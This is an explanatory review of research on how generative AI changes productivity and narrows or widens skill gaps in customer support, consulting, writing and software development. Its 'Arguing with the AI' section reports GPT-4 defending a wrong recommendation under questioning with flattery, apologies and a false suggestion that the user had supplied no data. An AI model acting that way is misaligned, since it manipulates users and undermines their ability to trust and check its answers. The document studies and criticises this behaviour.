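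Workers who are good at checking suggestions may still settle for an adequate one. In Huang and colleagues' model, workers who are better than the AI may accept its output to save effort, and in customer support those workers would mostly be the top performers. Managers estimated that bonuses for targets such as chats per hour and problems solved made up 20% to 40% of take-home pay, so a faster but slightly worse reply could have been worth sending.

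Chance may also explain part of the decline. Workers who have just had three unusually good months tend to do a little worse afterwards, and the check for this effect used problems solved per hour, not the two quality measures that fell.

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a later trial at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. They followed 5,940 customer service workers, all with less than a year in the job, for four weeks in early 2024. About half, chosen by lottery, got an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen language models. At the start of each chat, it proposed a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which the worker could send with one click, edit or ignore. On average, access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 8.2% and raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. It did not change how many customers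 came back with the same problem within three days.

Ni and colleagues divided the workers into fifths by their ratings in the four weeks before the trial. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest fifth, 0.19 in the second and 0.08 in the third. It had no clear effect in the fourth and lowered ratings by 0.28 points in the highest. The gap narrowed, but the best workers still had the highest ratings.

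These effects may be exaggerated. If the fourth group's effect is counted as zero, the five groups' effects average about 0.16 points, nearly four times the effect for all workers together. The groups may have contributed different numbers of rated chats, which would explain some of the mismatch. But customers rated only about 15% of chats, so luck probably put some workers in the top and bottom groups. Those workers' ratings would tend to move back toward the average even without AI, and the estimates may not fully remove that change.

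The trial also offers a rough measure of checking. Ni and colleagues compared the assistant's diagnosis with the type of problem the worker recorded at the end of the chat. Workers in the lowest fifth used 40.4% of the suggestions that matched and 37.0% of those that didn't, while those in the highest fifth used 19.7% and 15.5%. The best workers were more sceptical of all suggestions but little better at telling good ones from bad. This measure could miss some errors, since a worker who accepts a wrong diagnosis may then record it as the problem. Still, it gives no sign that differences in checking ability explain the very different gains.

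The usage data also count against over-reliance as the reason for the decline in the highest fifth. These workers used the assistant in 18.3% of chats, compared with 39.3% for the lowest fifth, and were no less selective. Extra checking didn't slow them down either. They took 6.4 seconds on average to accept or reject a suggestion, while the lowest fifth took 7.7.

Ni and colleagues instead suspect that the assistant disrupted how top workers juggled several chats at once. They estimate that going from never using the assistant to using it in every chat would make a top worker spend 24% more time away from a given customer, though the statistical evidence for this increase is weak. The worker would also reply 15% to 17% more slowly in the later stages of the chat, and the share of customers returning within ten minutes would rise by 3.5 percentage points. When top workers left a chat, about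 half the time they went to the opening stage of another one, where the assistant was available. This explanation remains tentative because the lottery did not assign the switching between chats. If it is right, the losses came from neglected customers and not from errors the workers failed to notice.

### Other customer-facing work

Newer workers also gained more in another randomised experiment, which Zhang and Narayandas ran for a year with 138 customer service workers and more than 250,000 chats. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, suggested replies made workers respond 22% faster on average, and the estimated reduction in response time for someone completely new was about 70%. The suggestions barely improved the mood of customers who complained repeatedly about problems such as failed deliveries. Workers could answer these customers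 more quickly and kindly, but they could not fix the deliveries.

AI does not always narrow the gap between less and more skilled workers, even in similar work. *AI and jobs* describes an experiment with 40 sales workers and 3,144 customers in which an AI chatbot made the less skilled workers slower. The chatbot filtered out uninterested customers, which left the workers with more difficult cases. The ability to check AI output had little to do with this result, because the chatbot changed which customers the workers dealt with.

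### Writing that needed little checking

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) found that AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers in a task where checking mattered even less. In early 2023, they paid 453 university-educated professionals to write two short pieces typical of their jobs, such as press releases, brief reports and delicate emails. Between the two tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second piece. The others signed up for an unrelated program so that both groups had the same hassle. Experienced members of the same professions graded the writing from 1 to 7 without knowing who had been offered ChatGPT, and participants earned more money for better grades.

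People without ChatGPT spent an average of 27 minutes on the second piece. Those who could use it took 40% less time, and the quality of their writing was 18% higher. The gap between writers also narrowed. Without ChatGPT, people who did well on the first piece tended to do well on the second (a correlation of 0.41), but this link was much weaker with ChatGPT (0.14). Writers with low grades on the first piece improved by one or two points, while those with high grades kept their grades and saved about ten minutes.

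In the group offered ChatGPT, 33% reported submitting its first output unedited and 53% reported editing it. An earlier working paper version of the study, by Noy and Zhang, put the unedited share at 68%. People who edited were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text, and typically changed a placeholder or moved a sentence. People who spent longer at this stage did not get better grades. ChatGPT users also scored no higher on average than unedited ChatGPT text that the researchers submitted for grading.

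This suggests a reason for the levelling. If everyone hands in roughly what ChatGPT wrote, everyone reaches a similar level, and the people who write worst on their own gain the most. They don't need to be able to check the text as long as it is good enough, and here it usually was, because the tasks called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic prose. Noy and Zhang did not require precise factual accuracy, partly because thorough fact-checking could have exceeded their grading budget, so an invented but plausible statistic might not have lowered a writer's grade. Noy and Zhang expect the need to check facts to reduce the time savings in real jobs.

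### When should levelling appear?

In both the support study and the writing experiment, people could accept AI output with little risk, so the weakest had the most to gain, as in the earlier example of a reliable AI. The same reasoning would explain why weaker management consultants gained more on tasks that suited the AI. The gap between weaker and stronger workers should therefore narrow where checking is easy or little needed, and this narrowing does not refute the claim that checking ability matters elsewhere.

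The models in these two studies were far weaker than today's. In the Alibaba trial, a newer model also narrowed the gap between workers, but that model is now old too. A more reliable assistant should make it safer for novices to accept suggestions in this kind of work, but it may also help experts more than GPT-3 did.

None of these studies deliberately varied how hard the output was to check, so their results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that weaker workers gain more because they have more room to improve. The two explanations predict different results on tasks where the AI is often wrong in ways that users cannot easily see. Novices should still gain the most on such tasks if only room to improve matters, but they may do worse than they would have done alone if the ability to check the output matters.

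## Why did the same AI help consultants on one task and mislead them on another?

In 2023, some management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to develop a new shoe, while others used it to advise a fictional company. GPT-4 made a mistake on the second task that was easy to miss. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI greatly improved the work on the shoe but made consultants less likely to give the company the right advice.

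### The shoe project

The 758 participants were early-career consultants. Each first did a task without AI to measure their unaided skill. They were then randomly assigned to three groups. One continued without AI, another got GPT-4, and the third got GPT-4 along with videos and documents on how to prompt it effectively. Consultants who made an honest effort earned credit towards their annual bonus unless they finished in the bottom 5%, and supervisors were told who finished in the top 20%.

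About half the participants (385) worked on the shoe. The project had 18 parts, such as proposing ten ideas for a neglected market or sport, dividing footwear buyers into groups, and writing a press release. Business students graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the parts than those without it, worked 25.1% faster, and received grades about 32% higher. The average grade was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the lesson.

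Polished prose could have impressed the graders more than the content deserved. But when design students with footwear experience regraded the project, they put the benefit even higher, at 36% to 39%. The benefit was only 12% to 14% when they rated the creativity of individual shoe ideas.

Consultants in the lower half by unaided skill improved by 31% and those in the upper half by 11%, according to the Digital Data Design Institute's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). These figures compare each person's grade on the shoe project with their earlier grade on a plan for a new drink, so they mix the effect of AI with any difference between the two tasks. Both are below the 32% gain over the group without AI, which suggests that the shoe project was harder or its graders stricter. Luck on the drink task would also make the gap between weaker and stronger consultants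 appear to narrow more than it did. Still, the customer support studies would lead one to expect weaker consultants to gain more here, since few of the AI's suggestions for a shoe could be flatly wrong.

### The brand case

The other 373 participants received a spreadsheet of a company's financial data and notes from interviews with its employees. They had to tell the chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. BCG uses similar cases in job interviews. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested and adjusted this one beforehand so that GPT-4 would recommend the wrong brand if someone simply pasted in the instructions and materials.

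| Group | Right brand | Average time | Persuasiveness and coherence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompting lesson | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Most consultants with GPT-4 still chose the right brand. But AI must have misled at least a sixth of those who would have solved the case alone, and more than a quarter of them in the group that had the lesson. In the earlier formula for accuracy with AI, p was close to zero on this case, so the results put r, how often people are right when the AI is wrong, at roughly 0.6 to 0.7.

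The graders who scored persuasiveness and coherence did not know the right answer. Using AI raised these scores even for consultants who chose the wrong brand. After adjustment for differences between participants, wrong recommendations written with AI scored about 7, while correct ones written without AI scored about 6. A manager who judged the recommendations by how well they read would often have preferred a wrong one.

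### What it took to catch the error

The spreadsheet looked complete, and GPT-4 processed its figures correctly, but the interviews contained details that changed what the figures meant. For example, one brand might have the fastest sales growth in the spreadsheet, while a manager mentions in an interview that half of those sales came from a single order that will not recur. A consultant who rechecked the AI's arithmetic would find nothing wrong. To catch the error, the consultant would have to read the interviews, notice the remark, correct the figures and compare the brands again, which is most of the work of solving the case.

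Most of these consultants could do that work. They had just completed a similar case by hand, about the company's sales channels, and 84.5% of those without AI solved the brand case. The losses therefore came largely from people who could have found the error but didn't do the work. Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI's recommendation. The shorter times fit this explanation but do not prove it, because AI also speeds up the writing.

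In the models of checking, people can do worse with AI for two reasons, and both may have applied here. Consultants may have overestimated GPT-4 because it was good at the persuasive writing that the case also required and gave convincing arguments for its recommendation. They may also have had little incentive to check its work, since they could move on as soon as they finished and a wrong answer had little consequence for them unless it put them in the bottom 5%.

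The prompting lesson slightly improved the work on the shoe, but the consultants who had it did worst on the brand case. They were 10.6 percentage points less accurate than those who had GPT-4 without the lesson. A gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the lesson made no difference, so the evidence that it did harm is weak. If it did, perhaps that was because practice at getting good answers from the AI made people trust it more.

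Consultants with more unaided skill did better on the brand case, but it is unclear whether that skill protected them from the AI's mistake. Those who had solved the earlier case were about 11 points more likely to choose the right brand, and those with more than a year at the firm were about 12 points more likely than newer colleagues. These estimates combine all three groups, so they don't show whether AI harmed stronger consultants less than weaker ones, and the paper doesn't make that comparison for the brand case. If AI lowered everyone's accuracy equally, consultants who had solved the earlier case would have been less likely to choose the right brand with AI than those who had failed it would have been without AI.

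### The jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe the limits of AI as a "jagged technological frontier". Tasks that people find about equally hard can fall on opposite sides of it, even within one project. People normally judge how reliable a colleague will be on a new task by how hard it seems and how well the colleague did on similar ones. A jagged frontier makes both guides less useful. In the models' terms, workers may know roughly how accurate the AI is on average but not know p for the task in front of them, so they cannot tell which answers are worth a time-consuming check.

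The idea does not predict where the frontier lies. Dell'Acqua and colleagues learned which tasks suited GPT-4 by testing them, and their only task outside the frontier was one they had designed for the AI to get wrong. The results therefore do not show how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work. They also do not show where AI fails now, because much stronger models have replaced GPT-4. They do show that people can accept a wrong answer from AI even when they have the skill to correct it.

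The choice of measures also sharpened the contrast between the two tasks. Unlike the shoe project, the brand case had a right answer. When graders judged only how well participants presented their work, AI improved their work on the brand case too.

### Arguing with the AI

Some consultants tried to check GPT-4's recommendation by questioning it in the chat. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study by Steven Randazzo, Katherine Kellogg and colleagues that logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who did this on the brand case. GPT-4 generally defended its original recommendation, and did so more intensely as the consultants pushed harder.

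The replies first added statistics and other information that supported the recommendation. If the consultant pressed further, the replies included apologies, flattery and promises of more effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. As the questioning continued, the replies used a wider mix of arguments, claims of credibility and friendly language. One reply apologised for the confusion and then suggested that the consultant had not supplied any financial data.

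Questioning the AI is a weak check because the system that produced the answer also produces the defence. In the brand case, a consultant could receive several more paragraphs of correct calculations from the spreadsheet that don't help them find the detail in the interviews. Walsh advises checking facts outside the chat, asking for neutral replies, and having a separate AI system criticise the output.

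Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that the study had 244 consultants, the same number who had GPT-4 for the brand case. If the 72 were the consultants in that group who questioned GPT-4's recommendation, about 70% of the group never questioned it in the chat, though they may have checked it in other ways.

The study describes how GPT-4 responded when consultants questioned it, but it cannot establish how many of them gave up the right answer because of its replies. The consultants decided for themselves whether to question it, and those who did may have differed from the rest. The commentator Stephen Downes also objects that the model dates from 2023, which is a good reason not to assume that current systems respond in the same way. His doubt that the case has a correct answer is less convincing, since 84.5% of the consultants without AI independently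 chose the intended brand.

### Data science for non-specialists

The brand case was close to the consultants' usual work. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports an experiment in which BCG consultants attempted data science tasks outside their usual skills. The team, which included BCG and OpenAI employees, ran it in spring 2024. They randomly gave some consultants ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, and a short lesson in using it for technical problems. The others had a lesson in using Google and programmers' question-and-answer sites. Each consultant was assigned two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each, and 487 completed both. A separate group of 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI to set a benchmark.

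Wiles and colleagues designed three tasks that ChatGPT would get wrong on its own. The first was to write code that cleaned and combined two datasets, the second tested statistical understanding, and the third was to build a model that estimated how predictable football matches were. Even so, consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than consultants without it on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 18 points higher on prediction. On coding, they came within 14 points of the data scientists, while consultants without AI were 63 points behind.

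GPT-4 would have been wrong on its own in both this experiment and the brand case, but it helped consultants with the coding task in this one. One difference is that most consultants could solve the brand case without AI, while none of those without ChatGPT completed the coding task correctly, so wrong answers from it could do much less harm. Even with ChatGPT, only five completed the task correctly, but the scoring gave credit for each correct step, so a partly right answer could still raise a consultant's score. Some coding mistakes are also easier to notice, because the program stops with an error message that at least shows something is wrong.

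One question in the statistics task asked participants to find the errors in an AI-written plan for predicting which couples would take out a mortgage. Those with ChatGPT scored 39 points higher on it than those without. AI can therefore help people check AI output in a field they don't know well. However, these participants knew from the question that the plan contained errors. The novices who built staff models in Ma and colleagues' study and the consultants on the brand case had no such warning.

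The gain from ChatGPT also varied with how much coding experience people had:

| Coding experience | Gain in coding | Gain in statistics | Gain in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +55 points | +31 points | +9 points |
| Basic | +42 points | +17 points | +14 points |
| Competent | +51 points | +16 points | +27 points |

People who had never coded gained the most on the statistics task, but on the prediction task, competent coders gained three times as much as people with no coding experience. Participants had to choose their own method for the prediction task and decide what counted as predictable, so they had less to guide them in judging ChatGPT's suggestions. The coders' larger gains would fit the claim about checking ability, but the differences on this task are uncertain enough that they could be due to chance.

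The benefit lasted only while people had the tool. When they later answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, those who had used it earlier did no better than those who had not. Wiles and colleagues also described four problems that GPT-4 nearly always got wrong and asked people how likely it was to solve each one. Both groups were far too optimistic, and those who had used ChatGPT gave estimates 5 to 10 points higher. This partly supports the idea that the prompting lesson in the earlier experiment increased misplaced trust. The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, recommends AI for this kind of unfamiliar work but warns that employees may not know enough to notice when it is wrong.

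### When outsiders edit a good draft

People who cannot judge AI output may also spoil output that is good. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) compared three groups of employees at a large British firm in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, using work that only one group normally did. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) identifies the firm as IG Group, a financial technology company, and gives the numbers. The 78 participants were writers who regularly produced articles for the firm's website, marketing specialists who did not write articles, and technologists (software developers and data scientists) with no background in writing or marketing. They planned an article and then wrote it, some with AI and some without. Executives scored the results from 1 to 5.

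AI removed the gap between specialists and outsiders in planning. Writers averaged 3.82, marketers 3.04 and technologists 3.02 without AI, compared with 4.12, 4.18 and 4.05 with it. In writing the article, marketers with AI (3.92) nearly matched writers with AI (3.96), but technologists scored 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without it. Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point at which AI stops closing the gap a "GenAI wall", and argue that it depends on how far a person's own knowledge is from the task.

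Interviews after the experiment suggested why. Candelon and Bojinov (2026) report in *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* that marketers could tell which parts of a draft were worth keeping, while technologists judged the drafts as if they were technical documents. The technologists cut promotional language, made articles too short to do well in search engines, and removed the lines that invited readers to take the next step. One data scientist removed large parts of a draft because he preferred clear, direct articles.

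Mistakes of this kind lower h in the formula for accuracy with AI, where h is how often the user is right when the AI is right. If the interviews are reliable, telling these technologists to be more sceptical of AI would have made their articles worse.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The 78 participants were divided among three occupations, each with and without AI, so each average comes from only about 13 people. Technologists may also differ from marketers in how well they write or how much they care about such an article. Harvard Business Review reports that many technologists pasted in the AI's suggestions, which would not have made those suggestions worse. Scores for unedited AI drafts, such as those Noy and Zhang collected in their writing experiment, would help to show whether editing lowered the quality.

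Candelon and Bojinov connect the result to the jagged frontier, placing planning inside it and writing outside it. But marketers using AI wrote about as well as the specialists, so the frontier seems to depend on the user as well as the task.

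## Which programmers gain from AI?

Results differ on which programmers gain from AI. In trials at large companies, less experienced developers seemed to benefit most. In a study of open-source software, only senior developers clearly benefited. In another study, AI made very experienced developers slower.

The tools also changed between these studies. The earliest were coding assistants, which suggest code while a programmer types. Coding agents came later and can carry out a whole programming task and return the result.

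### New and junior developers at Microsoft

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials of GitHub Copilot, which at the time autocompleted code. The trials ran in 2022 and 2023 at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, and included 4,867 developers in total. Microsoft and Accenture randomly chose which developers got Copilot first, and the manufacturer randomised when each team got it.

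The main measure was the number of pull requests a developer completed each week. A pull request is a proposal to add finished code to a shared project. Using Copilot raised this number by 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The estimates for the three companies were 27%, 18% and 54%, but only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero. Many developers ignored the offer of Copilot, which made the results less precise. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered it signed up.

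Only Microsoft supplied data on experience. Cui and colleagues split its developers in three ways:

| How they split developers | Effect on the less experienced or less productive | Effect on the more experienced or more productive |
|---|---|---|
| Time at Microsoft | +39% | +13% |
| Job level | +40% | +7% |
| Pull requests before the trial | +33% | +24% |

All three comparisons point towards skill levelling, but chance could explain any of them. If experience made no difference, gaps at least this large would appear 21%, 13% and 65% of the time, respectively.

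There is stronger evidence that developers newer to Microsoft gained more from being offered Copilot, whether or not they used it. The offer raised their pull requests by 15%, compared with a 5% fall among longer-serving developers, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. However, newer developers were more likely to try Copilot and keep using it, so the comparison doesn't show that they gained more from the same amount of use.

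Checking a suggestion from Copilot took little effort because it was usually a short piece of code that appeared while the developer was already thinking about what to write next. Developers who had been less productive before the trial were only slightly less selective, accepting 25.9% of suggestions compared with 24.2% for the more productive. As in customer support, weaker workers could gain a lot without being especially good at checking.

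The computer could also do some of the checking. At Accenture, Copilot users tried to compile their code (turn it into a program that can run) 92% more often, but the share of attempts that succeeded fell by 17%. Cui and colleagues suggest that developers may have accepted Copilot's code and then compiled it to see whether it had errors. At Microsoft, the success rate barely changed, and coworkers approved a larger share of pull requests.

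### Senior developers in open-source projects

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found a different pattern in public code written in Python. They first trained a program to recognise AI-written code. The human examples were mostly functions (small, self-contained pieces of code) from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. To make the AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and another write a new function from the description.

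They then applied this program to about 31 million code contributions made by 160,097 developers in six countries between 2019 and 2024. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States. The newest users of GitHub, which hosts the code, used AI for 37% of their new Python functions, and the most experienced users for 27%.

Daniotti and colleagues estimated AI's effect on output by comparing each American developer's commits (saved changes to a project) over time, adjusting for trends that affected everyone. A developer who went from no AI to the 29% average made about 3.6% more commits a quarter. Senior developers made 6.2% more, while early-career developers showed no statistically significant change.

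Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers may be quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes, but they did not measure how well anyone checked it. In support, they cite a study in which access to AI let senior developers spend less time coordinating with others and more time coding. That could happen even if senior developers were no better at finding errors.

The study also did not assign AI use at random. A developer who starts an ambitious project may write more code and use more AI at the same time, which would make AI look more productive than it is. Mistakes in identifying AI-written code probably make the estimates too small. The result for early-career developers is also compatible with a modest gain that the study was too imprecise to detect.

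Counting commits should, if anything, favour developers who check code poorly. Someone who accepts faulty code and later repairs it twice makes three commits, compared with one for someone who gets it right the first time. Extra repairs therefore can't easily explain why early-career developers showed no gain.

### Experts who worked more slowly

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied developers who knew their projects extremely well. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

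The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, before the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and early-2025 versions of Anthropic's Claude. When AI was allowed, they could still choose not to use it.

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and 75% said they read every line of AI-written code. More than half said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and writing the code by hand.

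In a sample of screen recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. If a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, this work takes about 11 minutes, equal to more than half of the 19 extra minutes. Developers spent another 4% of their time, or about five minutes, waiting for the AI. They also spent time writing prompts, but they saved time on coding and searching for information, which offset some of the added time.

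The checking seems to have protected quality, since the finished work was similar with and without AI, but it also made AI less useful. These developers were probably among the people best able to judge code for their own projects, and they still lost time.

AI also slowed the developers down more on tasks they knew well. They would presumably have been best at checking AI output on those tasks, but they had the least to gain, because they could already do the work quickly. On unfamiliar tasks, some found AI very useful. One developer, using a Git feature for the first time, estimated that the work would have taken three more hours without AI. The comparison between familiar and unfamiliar tasks uses only about half the tasks, so it is less certain than the overall result.

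Some errors occurred because the AI lacked information. One developer described a line of code that had to stay because of an unusual case involving older versions of the software. The model had no access to this information, and the developer found such knowledge hard to put into a prompt. A newcomer to the project might not know about the case and could approve a change that removed the line.

### Feeling faster than the clock

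Before the trial, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had shortened them by 20%. A developer who spent 119 minutes on a task with AI and believed it had cut the time by 20% would have thought the task took 149 minutes without AI, when the true figure was closer to 100. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

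The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about how AI affected their speed. That effect is difficult to judge because nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time feel shorter. If they valued that ease, using AI may have been a reasonable choice even though it was slower.

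The developers' mistake fits Qi and Wang's model, in which workers who overestimate an AI can get less done with it than without it. The developers could have ignored the AI, so it should not have slowed them down on average if they had known its true effect and wanted only to save time. They misjudged the tool even though they were able to spot errors in the code.

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports, also found that people's assessments of AI coding tools are more positive than objective measurements. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) cites a study in which people with AI assistance wrote less secure code but felt more confident. Surveys that ask junior and senior programmers how much AI helps them therefore can't establish which group gains more.

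In a survey by METR published in May 2026, 349 technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2. METR doubts that the effect is so large. It also distinguishes gains on tasks people did before from gains on tasks they take on because of AI, and from gains in the total value of their work. For example, a developer might use AI to build a chart in one hour that would have taken eight by hand, but if the chart wasn't worth eight hours of work, the AI hasn't created eight hours' worth of value.

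### A second trial with newer tools

METR began another trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that developers now seem to be faster with AI, but that the data give an unreliable estimate of how much faster. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, unlike the interval for the slowdown in the first trial, which ran from 2% to 39%.

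METR thinks these figures understate the benefit of AI because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from joining.

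A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. AI would save 26% of the developer's total time, but if the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

Some developers also did other work while an agent ran, which made it hard to record how long each task took. The change among the ten returning developers, from slower to probably faster, therefore does not measure how much the tools improved, but it makes applying the 2025 result to experienced programmers today risky.

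The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The first trial suggested that AI would help more in such projects, but the estimated gain was smaller for the new developers than for the returning ones. The intervals are wide, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Who accepts the work of agents

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied how people use Cursor's coding agent. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, Sarkar compared 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with eight that did not. After the agent became Cursor's default way of generating code, organisations added 39% more code changes to their projects each week. The rate at which they reversed changes did not move significantly over the next six months.

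More experienced people accepted the agent's code more often. An additional 6.6 years of work experience was associated with a 6% higher acceptance rate, and the link remained after adjustment for role, sector and seniority. With autocomplete, by contrast, less experienced workers accept more suggestions. The data from Microsoft show a small difference in the same direction.

Being better at finding errors should lead a user to reject more of the same code, so experienced users may have accepted more for other reasons. They may have received better code because they gave clearer instructions or chose more suitable tasks. They may also have been quicker to recognise good code that a novice would reject out of uncertainty. In the formula for accuracy with AI, this would mean a higher h, which is how often the user is right when the AI is right.

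People's first messages to the agent give some support to the idea that instructions mattered. The trade publication LeadDev reports that almost two-thirds of them asked the agent to write code. Experienced programmers were more likely than others to ask for a plan or an explanation first. A plan is easier to check than a finished program because it is shorter, and correcting it prevents the agent from writing a lot of code based on a bad idea.

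Feng and Yun (2026) studied how much control software engineers keep when they use AI. Experienced developers stayed in control by delegating in detail, while novices struggled between relying on AI too much and avoiding it out of caution. Either habit could reduce how much a novice gains from AI, but only overreliance involves accepting bad code.

Acceptance rates are a poor measure of correctness, however. A busy senior developer might approve code after a quick look, and a cautious junior might reject code that works. Reversals did not change significantly, which is reassuring for organisations as a whole but does not show whether experienced people made better decisions than less experienced colleagues.

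Developers seem to test slightly more once they have agents. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after they adopted agents and compared them with 228 developers on projects without agents. Testing increased slightly, while coding effort stayed about the same. Tests can catch errors that a reader misses, so more testing could partly make up for weak judgement if the developer knows what to test.

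### What stronger models changed

Two studies from November 2026 tested much newer models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains an AI model. Researchers randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the stronger Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

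The second study found almost no benefit from a stronger model in everyday work. A US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked the pull requests of 297 Fable 5 users before, during and after the cutoff, and compared them with those of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. With access to Fable 5, the share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher (interval −1.4 to 4.3).

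Hua also looked at developers who switched to new Claude models at other times in 2026. After switching, they added 2.4% more pull requests a week to projects than developers who did not switch, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more.

These measures would miss many improvements. Before the switches, about 95% of pull requests already succeeded, so even a perfect model could have raised that share by only about five points. In a sample from the Fable 5 comparison, the developer who wrote the pull request also added it to the project in 95% of cases. A developer who did not notice an error could add the faulty code, and Hua would count it as finished work. A better model could reduce such errors without changing the figures.

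The METR task had a much clearer measure of success, since anyone can time a script. The models it compared also differed more than Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 do. The two results suggest that a stronger model can help a lot when progress is easy to measure. They don't show whether novices or experts gain more, because neither study reports results by experience.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Tool and period | Comparison | Measure | Result |
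|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete, 2022–23 | Random access at three companies | Pull requests per week | 26% more, with higher estimates for newer and junior staff |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Various tools, to the end of 2024 | The same developers over time | Commits per quarter | 6.2% more for seniors, no clear effect for early-career developers |
| Becker and colleagues | Cursor and chat tools, early 2025 | Random access for each task | Time per task | 19% longer for experts |
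| METR's second trial | Newer tools, including agents, from August 2025 | Random access for each task | Time per task | 18% shorter for returning developers, 4% shorter for new ones, both uncertain |
| Sarkar, as reported by RDEL | Coding agent | Organisations with and without access | Code changes added per week | 39% more, with higher acceptance by experienced users |

Studies can get different results depending on whether they measure output or time, because a person can produce more code while taking longer to finish each task. In METR's first trial, developers took 19% longer with AI but wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the expected size of the task. The difference in lines could be due to chance, but a study that counted only lines would have reported a large gain. Counts of pull requests and commits have a similar problem, because developers can split the same work into more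 pieces.

The percentages also refer to different amounts of AI use. Cui and colleagues estimated the effect of adopting Copilot, while Daniotti and colleagues estimated the effect of having AI write 29% of a developer's code. When Daniotti and colleagues converted earlier experimental results to that level of use, they got gains of 6.0% to 15.7%. Their own estimate of 3.6% is still lower, but it is much closer to those gains than to 26%.

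"Less experienced" means different things in the two studies. At Microsoft, it meant developers who had been there for less than the median time, which was between two and four years. Some may have had long careers elsewhere, and all had passed Microsoft's hiring process. Early-career developers on GitHub include anyone who has recently started publishing code, so many may be much less skilled. Gains could be largest for people in the middle, who know enough to use AI code but are still slow at writing it. That would fit both studies, although neither tested it.

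The developers in METR's first trial, by contrast, knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the projects' strict standards made every suggestion time-consuming to check. AI slowed them down, but it could still help an experienced developer working on an unfamiliar project.

Better tools may explain why experienced developers were slower with AI in METR's first trial but probably faster in its later one. They are a less convincing explanation for the conflict between the Microsoft and GitHub results. The GitHub data end in 2024, before agents spread rapidly in 2025, so the apparent advantage of senior developers did not depend on widespread use of agents.

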